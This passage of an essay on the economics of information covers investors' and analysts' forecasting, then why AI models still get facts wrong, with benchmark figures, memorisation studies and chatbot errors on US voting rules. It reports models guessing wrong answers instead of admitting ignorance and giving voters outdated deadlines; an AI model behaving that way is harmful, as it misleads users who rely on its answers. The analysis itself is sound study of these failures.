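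The sample covers American companies outside finance from 1962 to 2016. Large companies are the 500 with the highest market value. Fast-growing companies are the 30% with the highest market value relative to book value, and slow-growing companies are the 30% with the lowest. The estimates exclude movements shared by the whole market, so they reflect only what is specific to each company.

| Companies | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
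|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fast-growing | 36% | 40% | 57% | 44% | 95% | 95% |
| Small, fast-growing | 84% | 8% | 22% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Large, slow-growing | 4% | 9% | 4% | 10% | 38% | 3% |
| Small, slow-growing | 6% | 12% | 12% | 10% | 36% | 17% |

Only the first row has a statistically significant upward trend, of about 13 percentage points a decade. The estimates are rough. The 95% figures reflect a cap that the researchers imposed because the formula can give impossible values above 100%. The estimates also imply that investors lost most of their information about small, fast-growing companies between the 1960s and the 1970s, which is implausible. On this measure, the trend for large, fast-growing companies differs significantly from the trends for both slow-growing groups, but not from that for small, fast-growing companies.

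The working-paper version, Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2020), reports price informativeness without separating out the data, and shows a wider gap. In 1962, a large, fast-growing company whose price was one standard deviation higher than that of similar companies earned about 5.3 cents more per dollar of assets five years later. By 2010, the difference had grown to 9.3 cents. For small, fast-growing companies, it fell from 5.4 cents to roughly zero. It also fell for slow-growing companies of both sizes, from a lower starting point.

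Farboodi and colleagues explain the divergence by what the information was worth. An investor who discovers that a large company is underpriced can buy millions of dollars' worth of its shares, but there is much less to buy in a small company. In their model, the value of the first piece of information about a company is roughly proportional to

(size × growth multiple × uncertainty)²,

where the growth multiple is the ratio of a company's value to its yearly earnings. Doubling a company's size therefore makes it four times as valuable to study. If investors start with the most valuable matters, as the cutoff model predicts, extra capacity goes to the largest companies first. The researchers estimate that information about small companies was worth orders of magnitude less throughout.

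The explanation doesn't fit every decade. Large, fast-growing companies had on average 22 times the assets of small, fast-growing ones in the 1960s, 50 times in the 1990s and 23 times in the 2010s. Yet the estimate of investors' knowledge stayed at its ceiling after the gap narrowed. In one decade, large, slow-growing companies were the most valuable to study, but investors did not turn to them in the same way. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that research expertise takes time to build. They also can't rule out that information about large, fast-growing companies got cheaper faster.

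### Managers' forecasts of their own revenue

American managers have become better at predicting their own companies' revenue. Between 2002 and 2022, their published forecasts for the coming year became 24–41% more accurate, depending on how one measures the errors (Asriyan and Kohlhas 2026, *The Macroeconomics of Data*).

Forecasts also improve when the future becomes easier to predict, as in a calm economy. To test whether this explained the gains, Asriyan and Kohlhas removed the effects of anything that affected a whole industry in a given year, such as a recession, and found similar gains. Managers had therefore become better at predicting changes specific to their own companies. Those changes had, if anything, become larger since 2002, which should have made forecasting harder.

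Larger companies forecast more accurately. When the researchers grouped companies into five sizes by number of employees, the squared error in the smallest group exceeded that in the largest by about twice the overall average, and the gap shrank with each step up in size. The link between size and accuracy remained after they allowed for the volatility of each company's revenue or productivity, a check that matters because small companies may have more erratic revenue. The link also appeared in a separate survey about the national economy, where every company was predicting the same outcome.

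The share of large companies in the sample, meaning those with at least as many employees as the top fifth had in 2002, also nearly doubled. Asriyan and Kohlhas calculate that the change in company sizes can account for about 80% of the improvement in accuracy. Once they allow for size, time has no significant effect on accuracy. A company of a given size thus forecast only a little better in 2022 than a similar company had in 2002, even though computing had become far cheaper.

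A fixed cost of information would help explain this. Suppose a forecasting department costs $2 million a year and its forecasts save 1% of revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue would save $5 million and sets one up, while a company with $100 million would save only $1 million and doesn't. If cheaper computers cut the department's cost to $1.5 million, the smaller company still wouldn't set one up. It would start forecasting well if its revenue grew past $150 million, or if the department's cost fell below $1 million, which may not happen if salaries make up most of it.

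Better forecasts may also help companies grow, and Asriyan and Kohlhas don't claim that size alone causes accuracy. But they find that the same company's forecasts become more accurate as it grows and after it makes a large acquisition. Their sample includes only companies whose managers publish forecasts, and some of those managers may steer sales toward the published figure. The national survey avoids that problem for the comparison between large and small companies, but not for the improvement over time.

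Companies can become better informed without making their customers much better off. In Asriyan and Kohlhas's model of the American economy, two decades of better data processing raised productivity by 3.8–4.4% but welfare by only 0.3–1.4%. The welfare gain is at the low end if companies can use what they learn about customers to charge each one the most they will pay.

### Better at next year, worse at year four

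Stock analysts can now buy card payment records, satellite pictures of shops' car parks and counts of social media posts. This alternative data mostly concerns the next few months. A full car park helps analysts estimate a retailer's sales this quarter, but it does little to help them predict whether the retailer's strategy will work in four years.

Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2021), in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, measured how well an analyst's forecasts explained the variation in earnings among the companies that analyst followed, using forecasts by 14,379 analysts from 1983 to 2017. From 1993 to 2017, the share of variation explained rose by 11.5 percentage points for forecasts less than a year ahead. It fell by 11.5 points for forecasts more than three years ahead and by 20 points for those more than four years ahead. The gap between short-term and long-term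 forecasts also widened for individual analysts over time, so changes in who was forecasting can't fully explain it.

Cheaper short-term information does not have to harm long-term forecasts. In Dessaint and colleagues' model, it does so only if working on one task makes the other more tiring. Suppose each hour of research is worth $42 to an analyst, who spends x hours on the short term and y hours on the long term at a total cost of

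ax² + y² + cxy.

The last term is the cost of switching between two kinds of work. When new data make short-term research easier, a falls from 2 to 1:

| Cost of combining the tasks | Short-term hours, before and after | Long-term hours, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 10.5, then 21 | 21, then 21 |
| c = 1 | 6, then 14 | 18, then 14 |

In the second row, the analyst does more research in total but less on the long term. Long-term forecasts can still improve if next year's earnings are a good guide to later earnings, because the extra short-term research then informs both forecasts. Long-term forecasts get worse if next year's earnings are only weakly related to later ones.

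To test whether alternative data was responsible, the researchers looked at StockTwits, a social network where investors discuss shares. Its users' opinions predicted companies' growth in the current and following year but not after that. The network spread to some companies sooner than others, so some analysts had more of these opinions to read. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure raised the explained share by 0.5–0.7 points for forecasts up to a year ahead and lowered it by 1.5–1.9 points for those more than two years ahead. The shift was stronger among analysts who followed many companies and so had more tasks to combine.

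These effects are much smaller than the long-run decline. A summary by the Swiss Finance Institute, *The Impact of Alternative Data on Financial Forecasting and Capital Allocation* (2026), attributes about 20% of the deterioration in long-term forecasting to alternative data. Long-term earnings may also have become harder to predict, regardless of what analysts did. However, analysts seem to have overlooked some useful evidence. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) describes a forecasting model that uses managers' remarks on earnings calls. Its one-year forecasts beat analysts' by only about 8%, but the remarks were more useful for medium-term and long-term forecasts.

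An analyst can reasonably neglect the distant future and still leave others worse off. According to the Swiss Finance Institute, a follow-up study by the same researchers found that companies in shipping, mining and utilities, whose projects take a long time to pay off, invest less than they should.

### Fast signals and careful ones

Cheap information can also make careful research less profitable. Dugast and Foucault (2018) show this in a model where investors can trade immediately on a raw signal, such as a burst of social media posts, or wait for a processed signal that reveals whether the raw one was true or noise.

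Suppose a share will turn out to be worth $90 or $110, with equal odds, and a post points to $110. The post is real information with probability θ and noise otherwise. If nobody has traded on it yet, the share costs $100. An investor who checks the post gains $10 a share if it is real, which is 10θ on average. Now suppose raw signals are so cheap that other investors have already acted on the post and raised the price to 100 + 10θ. Someone who checks it can still gain 10 − 10θ by buying if the post is real, or 10θ by selling if it is noise. The average gain is

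20θ(1 − θ).

If the post is 80% likely to be real, the gain from checking falls from $8 to $3.20. If it is 30% likely, the gain rises from $3 to $4.20, because the checker profits from other people's mistakes. In 2013, for example, a false report of explosions at the White House from a news agency's hacked account made American share prices drop and recover within three minutes.

In this example, checking becomes less profitable whenever the raw signal is more than 50% likely to be real. The threshold is somewhat lower in the full model. When checking is less profitable, fewer investors pay for careful research. Prices become more accurate in the short run but can become less accurate in the long run, because fewer people correct the remaining errors. As evidence that fits the model, Dugast and Foucault cite Weller's finding that prices contain less information about future earnings where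 algorithmic traders are more active.

Cheaper computing and more abundant data can have opposite effects on the quality of the predictors traders use. In *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2021), traders test possible predictors of share prices one after another and stop at the first that is good enough. Suppose a predictor is equally likely to earn any amount from $0 to $100. If each test costs $2, a trader should keep searching until one earns at least $80. If the cost falls to $0.50, the trader should hold out for $90. But if the new data also makes three out of four candidates worthless, the best threshold returns to $80. The trader then runs many more tests and ends up with a predictor no better than before.

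### Studying other investors

Investors can also learn about a company by studying the people who trade its shares. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $104. Some buyers may have good news about the company, while others, such as a pension fund, may just have money to invest. Someone who knows that the fund's purchases raised the price by $3 can infer that the news is worth about $1, without studying the company.

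Farboodi and Veldkamp (2019), in *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology*, model how investors divide their effort between data about companies and data about other people's trades as processing improves. At first investors mostly study companies, because prices contain little information to extract. As more traders become informed, data about trades becomes more valuable, and investors shift effort to it from company research. Prices in the model still keep getting more informative, because investors make better use of what others know. In the long run, both kinds of data grow in proportion, so data about trades only partly displaces company research.

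The American evidence is mixed. Farboodi and colleagues found that prices became noisier signals of company-specific information in all four of their groups. When they included movements shared across companies, they found that prices had become more informative. Farboodi and Veldkamp's model has only one risky asset, so it can't distinguish knowledge of the market as a whole from knowledge of individual companies.

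### One agent instead of a market

Some of these effects depend on competition. In Dugast and Foucault's model, checking a rumor loses value because rivals have already traded on it. An AI agent that assesses a contract for one owner usually has no such rivals, but a rough answer that is easy to get can still displace a careful one.

In the shop owner's original contract, a verdict that is right 80% of the time is worth $20 and one that is right 95% of the time is worth $35. Suppose the rough verdict costs $10 and the careful one costs $24. The owner buys the careful one, which leaves a gain of $11 rather than $10. If the price of the rough verdict then falls to $1, the owner buys that instead and gains $19. If the two verdicts err independently, buying the careful one as well isn't worth $24, whatever the rough verdict is. The owner is now $8 better off but wrong four times as often, and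 the loss compared with knowing the truth has risen from $5 to $20.

This happened because only one kind of thinking got cheaper. If both prices had halved, the owner would have kept the careful verdict. AI agents may often face similarly uneven price changes, since the price of matching an older model falls much faster than the price of using the best one. An agent that switches to a small, cheap model for routine questions may then answer some of them less accurately than when it used a better model for everything, but its owner may still be right to prefer the switch.

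Combining short-term and long-term forecasts may be less of a problem for AI than it was for the analysts. A company can run one copy of a model on next quarter's earnings and another on the next decade's, so neither task takes attention from the other. The problem returns if both tasks have to share a fixed budget or a single long prompt, as in the mathematics exams where models neglected the later questions.

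AI also spreads fixed costs across more firms. A forecasting department serves one company, whereas a developer can train a model on tax law once and sell its use to millions of shops. A small shop can then know as much about tax as a large chain, which should narrow the gap that Asriyan and Kohlhas found. But the model won't know facts specific to the shop, such as which supplier tends to deliver late, unless someone records the deliveries and gives it access to the records. A shop with ten deliveries a year has much less reason to do this than a chain with ten thousand.

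## Which subjects do AI models still get wrong, and is that set shrinking?

Newer and larger AI models know far more of the lasting facts that people have written down. They still do worst on rare facts, and they also struggle with facts that have recently changed or are local, such as which suppliers deliver late to the small shop in the previous section. Some errors have little to do with the cost of computation, because developers also decide what to train a model on and whether to reward it for admitting ignorance.

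### Wrong answers and admitted ignorance

AA-Omniscience, a test from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, counts a model's wrong answers separately from the questions it declines to answer. The test covers business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so leaving a question blank neither raises nor lowers the score. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions it didn't get right, including those it answered only partly or not at all.

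In November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported a top accuracy of 39%, which Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, and only three models had a net score above zero. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, at 54. From these figures we can work out what each model did with every 100 questions:

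| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 39 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Claude made fewer errors than the 2025 models mainly because it answered more questions correctly. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time instead of leaving the question blank. Gemini answered fewer questions correctly but usually left a question blank when it was uncertain. If a right answer is worth one dollar to a user, Gemini is the better choice when a wrong answer costs more than about 54 cents.

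The improvement since 2025 is probably larger than the table suggests. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, which lowered most models' scores. On the older questions, the best net score had risen from just above zero to 33 by March, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Leaked questions don't explain the high scores, since net scores on published and secret questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

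Artificial Analysis scales each field's scores between the best and worst model in that field, so the scores show which model is strongest in law but not whether models in general do worse in law than in medicine. A model with a good overall score can still be weak in one field, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* notes, so a law firm and a hospital might do best with different models.

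SimpleQA and similar tests of factual knowledge don't measure how much models get wrong overall, because researchers deliberately choose questions that models answer incorrectly. OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, after models had mastered older trivia tests. GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on it, according to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions that are more reliable, which models must answer without tools. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test of facts that people want to know and that Wikipedia contains, but it uses questions that were difficult for a group of open models. A model that gets half of such questions wrong may still correctly answer almost everything that people usually ask.

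### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A wrong answer from memory doesn't prove that the model never learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models had stored each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They left out facts that a reader could guess from the passage.

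The researchers then asked about the same facts without the passage. For example, they might ask where Oasis played its first gig and, in reverse, which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it gave mostly correct answers to two versions of each question.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer at once, and 11–12% when they could reason first. The table compares facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth, for Gemini 3 Pro:

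| | Rarely visited pages | Often visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

So this model had stored nearly all the rare facts too, but it needed reasoning to recall many of them. Reasoning also helped with reverse questions. Without it, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts for direct questions and 74% for reverse ones, and with it the gap shrank to 2 points. In multiple-choice lists, the models could recognize the answers to both kinds of question about as easily, so they had apparently learned the connection in both directions.

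Reasoning before answering let the models built for it recover 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall immediately, but at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. More computation is therefore useful mainly when the model already has the information, as in the grade-prediction task, where examples of other students helped much more than longer reasoning did. The strongest models could recall 10–20% of the facts only by reasoning, so a developer or user who turns reasoning off to save money loses access to those facts, even though the model still stores them.

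The study also compared models of different sizes in Google's Gemma 3 family. The share of facts that a model had failed to store fell from 85% with one billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. But the larger models couldn't recall some of the additional facts they stored, and recall failures reached 33% of all facts even when the models used reasoning.

The results cover single facts from Wikipedia, which is a favorable test because developers likely train on Wikipedia and even its least visited pages cover things someone thought worth an article. Models have probably stored a much smaller share of facts about a village's bus timetable or a small company's products.

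### Why rare facts come last

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much parameters can hold by training hundreds of models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As the researchers added strings, the amount a model memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice the precision raised the limit by less than a tenth.

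*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a different set-up and found a much lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number evidently depends on the kind of model and data, but in both studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

This capacity is small compared with the amount of text models are trained on. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, or one byte for about every 1,900 bytes of training text. The ratio is rough because text compresses well and the largest model in the experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters, but an 8-billion-parameter model clearly can't memorize all of its training text.

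When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized particular passages until they reached capacity. With more text, the models memorized less of each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share. Similarly, the shop owner selling umbrellas and raincoats studied the weather and ignored what was peculiar to each product.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of which things a model learns first. They treat knowledge as a long list of separate facts and skills, and suppose that a model uses the one at rank k with a frequency proportional to

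k^(−(α+1)).

If training works well, the model learns the most frequently used items first. If each item takes the same number of parameters, a model twice as large learns twice as many items. With n items learned, the remaining avoidable error is proportional to n^(−α).

The researchers tested this on artificial data containing 500 small tasks, some far more common than others. The networks learned each task quite suddenly, roughly in order from most common to rarest. In Pythia, a family of real language models, errors in predicting text fell with model size as the formula implies, with an α of about 0.083, although the largest model didn't fit the trend.

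To see what doubling a model's capacity adds, suppose each user question depends on one fact, and the facts' frequencies follow this law. The table shows how many questions concern facts the model hasn't stored. The second column uses the α from the language models, and the third uses 0.4, from the artificial data.

| Facts stored | Questions missed, α = 0.083 | Questions missed, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
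| 1 million | 30.3% | 0.32% |
| 2 million | 28.6% | 0.24% |
| 1 billion | 17.1% | 0.02% |

With the smaller α, the first million facts answer about 70% of questions and the second million only another 1.7%. Halving the share of missed questions would take a model more than 4,000 times as large. The agent with very many tiny concerns likewise gained little from cheaper computation. With an α of 0.4, doubling the capacity removes about a quarter of the remaining errors. The 0.083 figure comes from predicting words, and users' questions may follow a different law. The table therefore shows how much the results depend on α, but doesn't predict any real model's accuracy.

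Michaud and colleagues propose that rarer skills take longer to learn because the network meets them less often. The later *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another, so learning twice as many takes about twice as long. This model seems to fit published results on training time better, though the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes how models improve. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites further evidence that models learn simple skills before the more complex ones that combine them. A common skill can therefore come late because it depends on others.

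The idea that models learn rare things last also has support outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) finds that the frequency of positions in board games such as Connect Four also follows a power law, which could likewise lead a program that learns by playing to master common positions first.

A rational agent would not learn facts in order of frequency. Suppose one fact comes up a thousand times and a mistake about it costs a cent each time, while another comes up once and a mistake costs $1,000. Mistakes about the first would cost only $10 in total, so a rational agent would learn the second first. A model that learns to predict text would do the opposite, because its training depends on how often a fact helps to predict the next word, not on what a user would lose if the model got it wrong.

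### Voting rules in October 2026

An ordinary person can lose something important through a small mistake about American voting rules. The rules differ between states and even counties, and they change between elections. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

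*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarizes a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which researchers put common questions from Google's search suggestions to seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

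In Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Answers across the whole study, which also covered candidates and campaigns, cited about ten sources each on average, so the study mostly tested how well the services found and used information, not how well they recalled it. Since some services did much better than others on the same questions, missing information can't explain most of the errors.

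When researchers asked the voting questions in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Anthropic responded that the researchers had partly used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the website and found similar results. Anthropic also said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions to improve its responses to people asking for voting advice. It added that requests about whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

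In a separate test, NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Meta, whose chatbot was also tested, pointed to its spending on safety and security. SpaceX, which makes Grok, didn't reply.

The cost of computation probably doesn't explain these errors. Suppose checking an official website costs one cent and lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 14% to 4%. The check is worth making if a mistake would cost the voter more than 10 cents, and most people who want to vote would value meeting the deadline at much more than that. But a developer that gives its attention to the most common requests may overlook a subject that rarely comes up, even when each request about it matters a great deal.

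Better data can help more directly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how the company connected ChatGPT in October 2026 to information from Democracy Works, an organization that compiles voting rules with state and local officials and watches for changes. Anthropic had tried sending Claude's users to a Democracy Works website in early 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Anthropic explained at the time that "our model is not trained frequently enough" to keep up with specific elections.

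### A subject that the developer removed

Moonshot wanted its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro to know less about cyberattacks than it could have, because a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from both the training text and the practice exercises before training the model for release, while trying to preserve its general programming skills.

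Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, since someone who understands how software works can often see how to break it. A developer who wants a model not to know such a subject may have to remove more as the model's general abilities improve.

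### Five causes of persistent errors

The same wrong answer can have different causes, and cheaper computation helps with only some of them.

| Cause | Example | Would cheaper computation cure it? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | Deliveries that a shop never recorded | No | Whoever could have collected the data |
| Capacity spent elsewhere | Rare facts that a small model hasn't stored | Yes, but perhaps slowly | The developer, who chooses the model's size |
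| No training reward for accuracy | A guess where the model could have left a blank | No | The developer |
| Deliberate removal | Cyberattack methods in Kimi K3.1 Pro | No | The developer |
| Effort withheld when answering | A stored fact that the model recalls only if it reasons | Yes, if someone allows the extra effort | The developer or user, and sometimes the model |

Data can be missing because of rational inattention, as when a shop owner doesn't record deliveries because doing so would take more time than it's worth. If the data exists but has changed since the model was trained, cheaper computation helps somewhat, because the developer can afford to train more often or let the model search more.

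A model's limited capacity reflects rational inattention by its developer if a larger model would cost more than its extra knowledge is worth. But the developer chooses a size for the whole model rather than judging the importance of each fact, and training then fills that capacity mostly according to how often facts appear in the training data. The importance of a rare fact may therefore never have been considered, even if a lot depends on it.

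A developer can also reduce the capacity a model needs by letting it search. *AA-Omniscience* points out that a small model with little knowledge can work well this way if it can identify what it lacks, because it can then look up those questions.

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model should guess even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. Under the net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, it should guess only when the chance is above 50%. A model that learned from the first kind of scoring will keep guessing whenever thinking doesn't settle the question, even if computation becomes free.

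The Decoder reports that larger models tended to be more accurate on AA-Omniscience but not less prone to hallucination, and that an Nvidia model with 9 billion parameters had a better net score than some much larger ones. Further training did help Moonshot, whose own test showed the share of false claims falling from 23.4% with Kimi K3 to 8.3% with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which builds on K3.

Developers have some incentive to make such improvements. The overall index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026 gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and would be right one time in ten if it guessed on the rest. Guessing would raise its accuracy to 64%, adding 0.4 points to its index score. But every question it missed would then have a wrong answer instead of a blank, which would lower its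 score by 5 points.

A model that guesses because its training rewarded guessing isn't doing so to save computation. The developer could still be rationally inattentive, if checking answers for accuracy during training would cost more than the developer expects to gain. Cheaper computation would then help only where a computer can check the answers.

Moonshot had the material but left it out to limit misuse, giving up some of the model's ability. It would have the same reason to leave the material out if computation were free, so deliberate removal isn't rational inattention.

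Limiting a model's effort when it answers is the closest parallel to the shop owner not studying a contract, and cheaper reasoning can make the extra effort worthwhile. But whoever sets the effort level usually makes that decision. The model decides only when it chooses how long to reason or whether to search, and models made those choices poorly in the exam and lookup experiments.

The five causes don't account for every error. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested couldn't recall 11–12% of the facts even when they reasoned. The models had stored most of these facts, but neither more capacity nor the usual amount of thinking was enough to retrieve them. The researchers expect better training to help, such as practice answering questions about what the models have read.

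### Narrowing for lasting facts, moving for changing ones

Among written facts that don't change, the set that models get wrong is shrinking. The best models have stored almost all the Wikipedia facts in one test, and the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by 29 points in a year even though the questions got harder. The order in which models become able to recall facts looks more stable. All the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had more trouble recalling rare facts than popular ones, so the remaining errors are increasingly about rare things.

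A subject whose facts change can stay difficult even as particular errors appear and disappear. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested answers to voters' questions in autumn 2025 and early 2026 and found that accuracy was improving, though answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. Other studies used different questions and standards, so their figures don't form a trend. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, but those answers covered much more than voting rules.

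A simple calculation shows why such a subject may never become fully accurate. Suppose that each month a share c of the facts a model has right go out of date, and that the developer corrects a share r of the outdated ones. The outdated share settles at

c/(c + r).

If 2% of facts change each month and the developer corrects 10% of the outdated ones, about 17% are out of date at any time. If cheaper computation lets the developer correct 20% a month, this falls to 9%. But if election officials then change rules more often, so that 5% of facts change each month, the outdated share rises to 20%, even though the developer's monthly correction rate has doubled.
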